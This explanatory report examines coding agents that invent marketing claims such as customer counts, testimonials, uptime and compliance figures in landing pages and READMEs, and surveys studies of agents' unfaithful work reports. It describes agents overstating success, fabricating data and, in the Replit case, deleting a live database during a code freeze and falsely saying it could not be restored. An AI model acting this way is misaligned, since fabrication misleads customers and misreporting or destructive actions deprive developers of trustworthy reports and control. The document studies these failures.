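# Invented Marketing Claims in Websites and Documentation Written by AI Coding Agents

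## What is marketing-style fabrication by a coding agent?

A coding agent, such as Codex, Cursor or Devin, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and completes software tasks over many steps with little supervision. Coding agents mainly write code, but they also write the text that accompanies software released to the public. This includes a README (the file visitors see first in a code repository), documentation, a changelog, and often a landing page that presents the product to potential customers. An agent fabricates when it puts a specific factual claim in this text and presents it as true without having a source for it.

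The three main kinds of invented claims are numbers, social proof and capability claims. Numbers are the simplest kind, and include user counts, speed-ups and satisfaction rates. Social proof is evidence that other people use or like a product, and an agent can invent all of it, including testimonials and customer logos. Capability claims describe what the product does or how well it does it, such as "99.99% uptime". These kinds overlap, since a made-up customer count is both a number and social proof.

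Whether a claim is fabricated depends on whether the agent had a source for it, such as the user's instructions, a file in the repository, a test result or a web page that the agent opened. An agent that guesses a figure has fabricated it, even if the guess turns out to be right. Copying a false figure that the user supplied is not fabrication by the agent, because the falsehood came from the user.

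### From a request for an app to a page of claims

Fabrication usually begins with a short request. Lovable, a company whose agent builds websites from chat messages, lists sample requests on its *Startup Landing Page Creator* page, including "Build me a landing page, use images". For that request, the customer gets three generated images, a visual theme and five sections. Unless earlier messages supplied facts about the product, the agent has none to put in those sections.

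Checking for truth is not an obvious part of the routine either. Replit, another company with an app-building agent, has a tutorial called *Launch a landing page* that takes the user from prompt to published site. The user checks that the text and pictures match the request and sends a test response through the form, but no step covers whether the statements on the page are true.

In shared code repositories, agents tend to write documentation as part of a coding task, often after changing the code. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 33,097 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that agents had opened on public projects. Of these, 41.5% changed documentation, including instruction files written for other agents. Only 9.6% changed documentation alone, while 32% changed both code and documentation. When the two changed at different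 times, the code changed first in 82.5% of cases. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), which draws on the same collection, counts 3,887 pull requests out of 33,549, or about 12%, whose main task was documentation.

Agents write a lot of the text by which outsiders judge software, and people do not always revise it much. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) found 1,478 documentation-related pull requests from agents and 519 from humans in popular projects that already used agents. They also looked at 119 files that a person had edited after an agent, and in 41 of them the person deleted nothing. The count of deleted lines doesn't show whether the review was careless or the text was good. None of these figures measures how often agents invent claims.

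### An invoicing tool with no customers

Suppose a developer asks an agent for an invoicing tool and gets one that works. The tool has one maintainer, 42 passing tests and no customers. The agent also writes a landing page with the phrases "Trusted by 10,000+ teams", "99.99% uptime", "SOC 2 compliant" and "the most delightful invoicing", and a testimonial from a Sarah Chen who "cut billing time by 80%". This example is hypothetical, but the name comes from a published account. In *The Illusion of the One-Day Build*, the pseudonymous developer 0x41414141 describes deleting a Sarah Chen testimonial from an AI-written page for a product without users.

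These lines look alike on the page, but quite different things would have to exist for each of them to be true.

| Claim | What could verify it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| "42 passing tests" (in the README) | The code: anyone can run the tests | 42 passing tests |
| "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" | An outside record: accounts or billing data | No customers |
| "99.99% uptime" | An outside record: logs of a running service | No service history |
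| "SOC 2 compliant" | An outside record: an independent auditor's report | No audit |
| Sarah Chen "cut billing time by 80%" | A real person, and her own figures | No such user |
| "The most delightful invoicing" | Nothing | Nothing needed |

The uptime figure allows about 53 minutes of failure a year, and nobody can establish it from the code without running the service over time. SOC 2 is a standard for audits in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. A lone maintainer could build a secure product and still have no audit report. The testimonial needs the most support, because Sarah Chen has to exist, to have used the tool, to have said those words, and to have cut her time on billing to a fifth of what it was.

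"The most delightful invoicing" is puffery, vague praise that no reasonable buyer would take as a factual claim. No evidence could prove or disprove it, so writing it isn't fabrication. Courts have their own tests for what counts as puffery. An advertiser would need substantiation for the rest of the page, meaning evidence in hand before making the claim. Adding a responsible person and a date to each row of the table turns it into a claim ledger, a working document that links claims to their evidence.

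An agent can read the code and run the tests, but it usually has no billing records, audit reports or customers to consult. Claims about tests are therefore the easiest for it to get right, but they are also the dullest. The repository doesn't contain the information needed to check the persuasive claims.

### Neighbouring problems

The Sarah Chen quotation is a hallucination, the broader term for a confident false or unsupported statement by a language model. The familiar kind is a wrong answer to a question, where the person who asked wanted that fact and has some reason to check it. Here the developer asked for a web page, and the agent added claims that are addressed to strangers and published under the developer's name. An unfaithful report is addressed to the user instead. It is an agent's account of its own work that its records contradict or do not support, such as telling the developer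 that 60 tests passed when the log records 42.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture, as when an agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes. Either may partly explain why agents invent customers, but establishing that a testimonial has no source does not require knowing why the agent wrote it.

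A placeholder is dummy content that someone means to replace before publication, and it is honest as long as readers can tell what it is. Replit's welcome page offers a ready-made prompt for an app for runners. Under the heading "Things to be honest about", Replit tells the agent to use a placeholder for elevation data that does not exist yet, and to flag it. 0x41414141 similarly added the label "Sample Data" by hand to charts that had shown random numbers.

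The same welcome page has a prompt for a fitness coach's site that asks for the line "Trusted by 500+ women worldwide" and a strip of "fake magazine logos". The prompt is a demonstration, but if someone ran it for a real coach with no such clients or press coverage and published the result, a human would have ordered the deception and the agent would have carried it out. Businesses were buying this kind of help before coding agents existed. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of 11,000 shopping websites, describes a plugin whose sellers advertised that it would create fake orders. The coach's prompt also requests a short quotation from each of three clients without giving the words. In that case the person orders the testimonials and the agent makes them up, so neither is clearly the only one responsible for the invention.

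Marketing-style fabrication overlaps with deceptive design, which covers interfaces that push people into choices, for instance by hiding costs or making cancellation hard. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found at least one such design in 55.8% of 1,080 shop components generated by four language models. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT added deceptive designs to websites unasked and without warning. According to heise online's *Generated online stores*, these designs included fake customer reviews. A fake review is also a fabrication, but a hidden cancel button is only a deceptive design because it makes no claim.

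### Lying and bullshit

The Sarah Chen quotation may be better described as bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, than as a lie. In *On Bullshit* (2005), Frankfurt argues that a liar must think he knows the truth, because he aims to lead someone away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need to think he knows the truth, because he picks or makes up statements to suit his purpose and doesn't care whether they are true. Frankfurt considers this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit, and names advertising among the fields with the most of it.

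One of Frankfurt's examples concerns Fania Pascal, who was recovering from a tonsil operation and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted because she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks her description was "excessively particular", since she knew that she felt bad but had no basis for the more specific claim. An agent that has just built an invoicing tool may likewise have some basis for writing that the tool could save time, but it has none for the 80% figure or for Sarah Chen.

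Frankfurt also observes that a liar inserts one falsehood at a chosen point and must fit it to the truths around it, whereas a bullshitter will fake the context too. The invented page, for example, includes a satisfied customer and a clean audit alongside the claim of 10,000 teams. Frankfurt also compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still wrong because of how it was made. For the same reason, this report counts an invented claim as fabrication even if it happens to be true.

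It is less clear that software can be indifferent to anything. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, think the word "bullshit" applies precisely because these programs cannot be concerned with truth. They separate hard bullshit, which requires an attempt to deceive, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of regard for the truth. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, adds that the attempted deception in hard bullshit is about the nature of the enterprise, and that Frankfurt seems to waver between the two kinds. *The Polite Liar* (2025) calls the minimal version "bullshit without bullshitter".

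*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes more to AI systems, treating them as capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It argues that researchers can study which outcomes a system favours and how it internally represents reality. On this account, an honest mistake matches a wrong internal estimate, a lie states the opposite of the estimate, and bullshit has little connection with it. The paper's Bullshit Index measures how weak that connection is. Its categories include the "unverified claim", an assertion without evidence or credible support, which is close to fabrication as defined here. They also include "empty rhetoric", which is close to puffery, and "paltering", the use of literally true statements to mislead.

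Some evidence suggests that models producing bullshit are not purely indifferent to the truth. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen models played a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter when choosing among four answers. A bullshitter choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time, but every model's accuracy differed significantly from that rate. The models also produced more reasoning text as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, and mostly about as much as they did as liars, which is hard to explain if they simply ignored the truth. Role-play on multiple-choice questions is very different from drafting a landing page. Still, someone who insists on "lie" could argue that an agent that created the repository an hour ago has strong evidence that the product has no customers.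 "Bullshit" is safer than "lie" because it assumes less about what the model believes. "Fabrication" assumes even less, because identifying it requires only a search for the claim's source.

### Borderline cases

A dummy testimonial can become a fabrication by mistake. For example, an agent might write the Sarah Chen quotation to fill out the layout and tell the developer in the chat to replace it, but the developer forgets and publishes the page. The quotation was a placeholder while its only reader knew what it was, but it became a fabrication on the live site, where visitors see a specific claim, presented as true, that nobody had a source for. That it was a mistake matters when assigning blame, but it doesn't help visitors, and neither does a warning comment in the page's code. If the agent had used a box reading "Customer quote here" instead, the same mistake would only have been embarrassing.

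The definition excludes exaggeration of a real figure, though exaggeration can still be harmful or unlawful. If the tool had 9,600 teams and the writer put "10,000+" on the page, the claim would be false, but it would overstate a real count, which a tool with no customers doesn't have. "40+ tests" would be a fair rounding of 42, but "hundreds of tests" would no longer be based on that count.

The hardest of these cases is a planned feature described in the present tense. Suppose a developer's request describes the finished product and includes the sentence "The app sends recurring invoices". The agent builds only one-off invoices, then lists recurring invoices in the README. The request gave the agent some basis for the claim, but it is evidence only of what the developer wants. The README describes what the software does, and the only good source for that is the code. This is therefore a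 fabricated capability claim, though a milder one than the audit, because adding the word "planned" would correct it. In the working sessions they traced, Gao and Chen saw no agent use documentation as a standard to check code against, though they could observe only the agents' actions and not any checking inside the model's reasoning. The mismatch may therefore stay in the README until a customer tries to send a recurring invoice.

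## What have agents invented on real websites?

Most of the documented cases come from developers who found invented claims on their own sites and wrote about them. Their accounts are detailed but can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because developers who never notice a false claim can't report it and those who knowingly leave one up have little reason to.

### The Mayasura landing page

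Mayasura is an open-source platform for setting up a brand online. AI sub-agents, which do parts of a larger job for a coordinator, built it in a day. In *I Deleted 1,462 Lines from My Landing Page*, Agent Paaru writes that the code worked but the landing page was fiction. The sub-agents were told to build a professional SaaS app (software that customers use over the web, usually by subscription). They followed the standard landing page template for such products and filled in every part of it, although Mayasura had no users and no plan to charge anyone.

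| On the page | What existed | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| "10,000+ brands", "50,000+ products", "1,000,000+ visitors", "99% satisfaction" | No users | Counts from the code: 16 templates, 34 fonts, 16 color palettes, 7 consumer channels |
| Six testimonials with names and job titles | No customers | Nothing |
| Free, Pro and Enterprise prices | No plan to charge | A guide to self-hosting |
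| A feature table against "Competitor A" and "Competitor B" | Made-up checkmarks | Questions with honest answers |
| "Limited early access!" | No waiting list | Nothing |

The page also had a row of made-up company logos, a cost comparison with rivals whose prices nobody had checked, and three kinds of "Start Free Trial" button for a product without a trial. The clean-up took 2.25 hours and removed 1,462 lines from the landing page. That total includes layout and buttons, so it does not show how many claims were false. One deleted line, "No credit card required", was true because people host Mayasura themselves, but it suggested a paid service that did not exist. Agent Paaru blamed the template's defaults and later recommended telling the agent in the prompt that the product is new.

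It is unclear who wrote this first-person account. Agent Paaru's profile on the blogging site DEV Community describes the author as an AI agent built with software called OpenClaw and running on a mini PC in Switzerland, but a human may have directed or edited the posts. 0x41414141 published almost the same text under another title, with added advertisements for web development, so the two posts count as one case. The Sarah Chen example above comes from 0x41414141's version. Agent Paaru's version is probably the original, because Agent Paaru also wrote about an earlier stage of what seems to be the same project.

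It is also unclear whether visitors ever saw the invented claims. Agent Paaru writes that deploying the page without the audit would have meant shipping "a fraudulent pitch page", so the audit apparently came before deployment. But the earlier post, *I Ran 23 AI Agents Simultaneously on One Codebase Overnight*, describes a run that ended with a live deployment, and one of the 23 agents had been working on the landing page, so some version of the page may have been public before the clean-up.

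During that overnight run, another agent building a testimonials feature filled it with realistic praise from people who did not exist. Programmers call such sample records seed data and use them during development because an empty display is hard to test. Agent Paaru deleted the testimonials before the morning review. They would have become fabrications if they had been left on a published site.

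### An "open now" badge on a dead form

A much smaller invention appeared on a personal website. In *The ‘open now’ badge AI wrote on my home page*, Tran describes three cards for a YouTube channel, a blog and an email list, each with a status line. The YouTube card correctly read "Coming soon", and the blog card showed a post count drawn automatically from the blog. The email card read "Open now", but the sign-up form below it was not connected to anything.

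Tran, a marketer who was building the site with AI, noticed the badge, changed it, and later connected the form. The post doesn't say whether the page was already public. Tran thinks the AI wrote "Open now" because it suited the rest of the design, and that it had no way to tell whether the form worked. The second point is doubtful because, unlike a customer count, a form that sends its data nowhere is usually visible in the code to a tool that can read the whole project. The blog card avoided the problem because its number came from data, while the badge was just text.

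### False benchmarks and features in documentation

READMEs contain false claims too, but it can be hard to tell who wrote them. MemPalace is an open-source system that stores a user's conversations with AI assistants and makes them searchable. HackerNoon's *Resident Evil Star Milla Jovovich Shipped an AI Memory System* quotes MemPalace's co-creator Ben Sigman, who wrote at the launch in April 2026 that he and Jovovich had built it "with Claude". Sigman advertised perfect scores on two memory benchmarks. A day later, Penfield replied in *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* that none of the benchmark scores were real.

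MemPalace's own list of corrections, *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026), identifies specific errors in the project's claims. The README had advertised "30x lossless compression", but the text in its example grew from 66 to 73 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) when compressed. The compression also lost information, and using it lowered the share of questions for which the search found the right material from 96.6% to 84.2%. The README implied that the system checked its stored facts for contradictions, but the code written to do this was not connected. A comparison table also gave two rival products scores of about 85%, but an outside audit found no published source for those scores.

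One of the perfect scores came from a real measurement, but it did not mean what readers would assume. MemPalace earned it on LoCoMo, a benchmark that tests an AI system's memory of long conversations, for finding the session that held the relevant material. Its search step could return up to 50 sessions, and the conversations had only 19 to 32, so it returned all of them. A language model then ranked the sessions, so the score measured how well that model read the conversation rather than how well the search worked.

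The rivals' scores come closest to fabrication as defined here, because they were specific figures with no known source. The compression example used a crude way of counting tokens, so it was an error with a bad source. MemPalace has since removed both the "100%" headline and the comparison with rivals from its README. But none of this shows that an agent invented anything. Claude may have written the README, but the claim of a perfect score also appeared in Sigman's own post.

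Authorship is clearer in a small example from Red Blob Games, a programming tutorial site. Its owner asked Claude to write a tutorial page and got one that "claims to be interactive but isn't". With a friend's better prompt, the coding agent Claude Code did produce interactive diagrams. A reader can catch this kind of false claim by clicking on the page.

Invented research data is much harder to spot. *Claude Code for Marketing Research* quotes the marketer Emily Kramer, who had Claude Code fill in 10,000 cells of data for her reports on the state of marketing and found that "some of it was made up". Readers of the reports could not have told which cells were invented. Kramer went back and did the research more methodically.

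### The same invented customers on unrelated sites

Names can help find such inventions even when no developer has reported them. Language models tend to reuse the same few names when they make up a person, and *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used those names to search for AI-written pages. The idea came from an earlier project, in which a Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in text that Claude had generated on five unrelated subjects.

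The study tested nine versions of Claude, about ten of GPT and one of Gemini with sets of 30 prompts, and counted the names in the answers. One set asked for a single fictional expert, such as a researcher in marine biology, and another asked for a fictional pair. A third set, given only to Claude and Gemini, asked for a trio.

The most common names differed between families of models. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about one expert, and paired it with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two. GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, peaked at 23% and was not regularly paired with any other name. Claude's most common names were Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, the "ghost couple" of the title, and in one version they appeared with an Amara in 20% of the trios. Both names became rarer in later versions of Claude, though unevenly.

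| Claude version | Vasquez, when asked for one expert | Vasquez and Chen together, when asked for two |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 6% | 0% |
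| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 10% | 3% |

Brzozowski and Chung describe a steady decline and in one place give the peak as 73%, but their tables show a peak of 66% and a rebound to 30% in Opus 4.5. This report uses the figures from the tables. With 30 prompts, each answer counts for more than three percentage points, so 6% means two answers and 10% means three. They also conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the names, but a change in training data could have made the names rarer unintentionally.

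The evidence that the two names tend to appear together is also weaker than the title suggests. In Sonnet 4's pairs, Vasquez appeared in 60% of answers and Chen in 30%. If the names were independent, they would appear together in about 18% of answers, or about five of the 30. They appeared together in seven. The link is stronger in Sonnet 4.5, where Chen appeared in only three answers, each time with Vasquez.

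Brzozowski and Chung then searched Google for the names and found them used for volcano experts, philosophy teachers and thriller heroes. Some commercial sites used them for satisfied customers. A digital agency's page had testimonials from Marcus Chen, an executive at a health company, and Elena Vasquez, a brand director at a software company. The portraits came from randomuser.me, a service that generates fake user profiles as placeholders. A cybersecurity company's testimonials page used the same two names for a head of infrastructure and a security engineer.

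It is hard to believe that these clients are real, because they have both fake portraits and two of the names Claude uses most often. The portraits alone wouldn't prove this, since a designer might use a stock face for a real client who sent no picture.

In their study's largest finding, Brzozowski and Chung identified 1,655 records of papers from two journals that do not exist on Zenodo, a public research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Nearly all of the records were registered in March and April 2026 with publication dates years earlier. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers.

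The experiment's main weakness as evidence about landing pages is that every prompt asked for fictional people, so it doesn't show whether a model invents customers when someone asks only for a landing page. The most common names also depend heavily on the role. Sonnet 4.5 never used the name Marcus Chen when asked for one expert, but Brzozowski and Chung cite a blog post by Jochen Voss in which the same version gave that name to a software developer in all 100 attempts. Sarah Chen, the happy customer on the Mayasura page, appeared in at most 13% of any Claude version's answers about one expert. A request for testimonials might produce different common names.

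The web searches can't show how common fake customers are. Both names in Claude's pair, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, appeared in the search snippets of 89% of the 515 pages collected for that pair, but the researchers had searched for those names. Estimating prevalence would require counting fake testimonials in a sample of commercial sites, which they did not do. The researchers also acknowledge that real people have these names.

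Readers also can't tell from a name which tool wrote the page, because the same names are common in text copied from a chatbot and text a coding agent wrote into a file. Templates spread the names further. Brzozowski and Chung found a testimonial template for the website builder Framer whose sample reviewers included an Elena Vasquez. Someone who uses it and forgets to replace the samples will publish fake customers without using an AI tool.

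### Invented users inside an app

The best-known case of an agent inventing people happened outside marketing, in July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin spent 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it as he went. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained on the eighth day that the agent was covering up bugs by "creating fake data, fake reports". He then reported that it had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

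The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

OODA Loop's *AI coding assistant lies, invents 4,000 fake users* adds that the agent had created 4,000 fictional user records. They resemble Mayasura's 10,000 brands, but they were inside the app, where no prospective customer would read them. If they misled anyone, they misled Lemkin about the state of his own software, so the incident is closer to an unfaithful report than to an invented marketing claim. OODA Loop also mentions that the agent admitted to fabricating data on purpose, but this is weak evidence of a motive, because the agent generates a confession the same way it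 generates any other text.

Fake user records can still become marketing claims. If a homepage displays a live count of the users in the database, 4,000 invented records become a public claim that 4,000 people use the product.

### Fake customers that people wanted

In a 2020 Indie Hackers forum thread, *Social Proof when you have none*, a founder said that nearly every landing-page checklist calls for social proof and asked whether people without customers just lie. In *I shipped a fake AggregateRating to my own site*, Ennes admits to making up a rating of 4.7 from 23 reviews when the site had three sign-ups. Ennes put the rating in markup that search engines read and visitors normally don't see, and removed it within the hour.

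AI makes this kind of deception quicker. In *AI Speed vs. Authenticity*, Lee describes using fake customers, including a "James K., Online Seller", and Reddit posts from people who did not exist to promote an app that proves photos are genuine. AI helped write the testimonials, and Lee knew they were false. Reddit users looked through Lee's earlier posts and exposed the scheme. James K. and Sarah Chen would look much the same to a visitor, who couldn't see from the site that Lee wanted a fake customer while an agent made up Sarah Chen without being asked. Only the instructions given to the AI show that difference.

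Those instructions are often not visible. *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Illegal on several levels"; Juul, 2026), an investigation for the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet, found Facebook advertisements in which happy, AI-generated customers used invented stories to recommend legitimate Danish companies. TjekDet had often seen this method in foreign scams. The Danish consumer council, Forbrugerrådet Tænk, looked at three examples and judged all of them misleading, though its opinion is not a court ruling.

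The companies responded that outside agencies had made and placed the advertisements. An agency may have ordered fake customers, or it may have asked for a persuasive advertisement and accepted what an AI tool supplied. It is unclear whether the companies asked if the people were real. An accident is less plausible here than on a landing page, because someone has to choose to advertise with a generated face and a personal story, but the finished advertisement doesn't show who made that choice.

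### After publication

An invented claim can stay online after developers retract it. On 7 April 2026, MemPalace's developers admitted that a claimed 34% improvement was misleading, because it came from a standard filtering feature. A week later, an outside audit found the claim still in the README and elsewhere in the project's public material. The developers could correct those pages, but they don't control AI search tools, which read pages across the web and may repeat what they find.

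*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes an experiment with an invented brand of luxury paperweights, whose website an AI builder produced in about an hour. Makosiewicz planted three conflicting false stories about the brand on a blog, Reddit and Medium, and published an FAQ on the brand's site that denied specific rumours. Eight AI products then answered 56 questions, many of which assumed something false.

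Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% of theirs and usually cited the official denials. Claude repeated none of the claims, but only because it kept answering that the brand did not exist. Before the claims appeared, Gemini's answers had also expressed doubt that the brand existed. Afterwards, they named an invented founder and placed the company in Portland.

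Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking how AI search describes a brand. Newer models have also replaced those in the test. Unlike in the Mayasura case, the false stories in the experiment were on pages outside the brand's official site, so the official site could contradict them. When a coding agent invents 10,000 customers, the claim is on the official site itself. The ChatGPT models did well because they relied on the company's own page, so they could also repeat whatever an agent had made up there.

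## How often do coding agents make claims they cannot support?

The cases above show that agents put invented claims on real pages, but not how often. To measure the rate directly, a researcher would need a sample of pages that agents wrote and a record of everything each agent had to work with, and would have to look for the source of every specific claim. The studies in this section instead measure how accurately agents describe their own work to the developers who use them. This related behaviour is easier to study because session logs already show which commands an agent ran and what came back.

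### Unfaithful claims in 435 work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly picked 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They tried to take one complete work report from each session, but 33 sessions yielded none. They excluded 16 reports as outside the study's scope and another 16 because they could not decide whether those were in scope, which left 435.

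One author compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second author checked the labels. A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. The lack of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. If the evidence was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved.

By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had exactly one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A typical report makes several claims, so 37% is not the share of claims that are false. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their detector, a program that flags unfaithful claims, imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful.

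The true figure for these reports may be higher than 37.24%, since the researchers may have missed some claims and could not resolve others. The rate for agents in general is harder to estimate. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions and publish them in public repositories, so they are early adopters, and the collection contains no private company code. Sessions that developers gave up on may have left no log, which would hide some of the worst failures. Much of the collection probably predates the current models, because the paper introducing it appeared in April 2026. Yang and colleagues use the percentage only to describe their sample, not to estimate the rate for the whole collection.

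### What the unfaithful claims were about

To find out which kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases, drawn from 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected the claim. An admission alone is weak evidence, since a sycophantic model may agree with any user who pushes back, but the researchers also compared each claim with the work records and set aside 56 that they could not settle from the records. Two of the researchers independently sorted the remaining 339. Their agreement was fairly good, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

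| Problem | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had pushed the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when the directory listed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One component blamed for silent audio, when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

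The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.

Agents most often overstated success by announcing that something was complete when a required part was missing, which they did in 110 claims. In another 71, the software failed under a condition that the agent had promised it would handle. In 56, the agent treated a small result as proof of a bigger one. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that it "should start normally", but it hung on the next attempt.

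These agents had usually done real work. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before pushing them to the wrong place. A claim like this exaggerates real work, whereas Sarah Chen's testimonial was entirely invented. Invented numbers were also rare here, though they were prominent on the Mayasura page. Only 11 of the 339 claims misreported a quantity, perhaps because an agent describing its own work can usually read the number from a log.

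The 69.3% partly reflects how the cases were found. A user who tries a broken feature learns immediately that it doesn't work, but may never notice a wrong explanation of why an earlier version failed. This set includes only claims that someone challenged.

In one example from the random sample, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the reader moves down the page. The list actually had a "Load more" button. The same line on a product page or in a README's feature list would be a false capability claim, and anyone with the code could have caught it.

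### Reports of success and reports of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors were all in the same direction. In this benchmark, coding agents build or improve other AI agents to order, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs, and the researchers test the results on cases the builders have not seen. The builders did badly, and even the best one averaged only 19.1 points out of 100 when starting from nothing.

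The researchers compared 61 of the builders' final reports with their logs, files and earlier feedback. These records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its bug-repair program produced the required output for both sample cases, but it had never run that version. In another, Qwen3.6 said that its research agent was complete and validated and that all citations resolved. One round earlier, it had received feedback showing a score of 5 points on each sample case and no matching citations.

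If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine being in the 40 success reports would have been under 2%. That calculation treats the reports as independent, which they are not, since five models wrote most or all of them. The pattern is also partly expected, because a report that admits failure makes fewer claims that could contradict the log. Still, it gives developers some reason to trust agents' reports of failure more than their reports of success.

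Nine of 61 is about 15%, well below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two figures use different standards. Wang and colleagues counted a report only if the builder's own records contradicted it, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. In AgentSWE, a builder that accurately reported success on its two sample cases made no false claim, even if its agent then failed every unseen case.

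The agents that the builders delivered also made false claims. In 33 runs, a builder successfully submitted new features for an existing agent, and in 13 of those runs the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One of these agents, built to document the effects of code changes, left four of its five required categories empty in every test but still declared its run complete.

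### Complaints from developers

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues (user bug reports and complaints on GitHub) from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures.

Of the confirmed failures, 86 involved what Al Hasan and Biswas call deception, in which an agent claims to have done or investigated something without evidence that it did. Fabrication, their term for forged evidence such as a fake test log, occurred in 53. Their definition is narrower than this report's, which does not require forgery. False assurance, the confident presentation of flawed or unchecked work, occurred in 50. One issue can have several labels, so these counts cannot be added to get a total.

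False assurances from coding agents can closely resemble marketing. One agent introduced 16 serious SQL injection vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker send commands to a database, and then presented its code as production-ready, a description that would also fit naturally at the top of a README.

These counts can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a complaint. They probably also leave out most invented marketing claims. People complain about failures that harm them, such as the 134 incidents in which an agent destroyed files or data. A developer may not notice an invented testimonial, and a customer who believes it has no reason to suspect an agent or file an issue with its maker.

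### True tables beside invented claims

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a single session in which a coding agent mixed accurate and invented statements. On 3 September 2026, Sánchez was preparing the paper with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. The model produced accurate tables from the experiment's result files but also made three unsupported claims about the paper. It misdescribed the purpose of a script, wrote that the paper had no test of questions requiring several linked look-ups, and based an imagined hostile review on a group of test models whose make-up it had not checked.

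Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. The model then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." Like the Replit agent's confession, this statement is poor evidence of why the model made the claims, but the source documents show that the claims were wrong. Sánchez treats the session as one observation and does not estimate a rate from it.

Mixing supported and unsupported claims matters because people often check a few claims and trust the rest. A visitor who confirmed the invoicing tool's 42 passing tests might well be more willing to believe its uptime figure, even though the tests don't measure uptime.

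A confident tone does not help readers tell the two apart. In the paper's main experiment, six models answered 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, accuracy fell by 4.1 to 17.8 percentage points, depending on the model. In this condition, the models rated their confidence at 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. Under more lenient scoring, that share fell to about half. No model declined to answer, though the required format left no obvious way to do so.

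### What the laboratories report

AI companies test their own models for honesty before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic found that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task, or to act as if it had received material that it had not.

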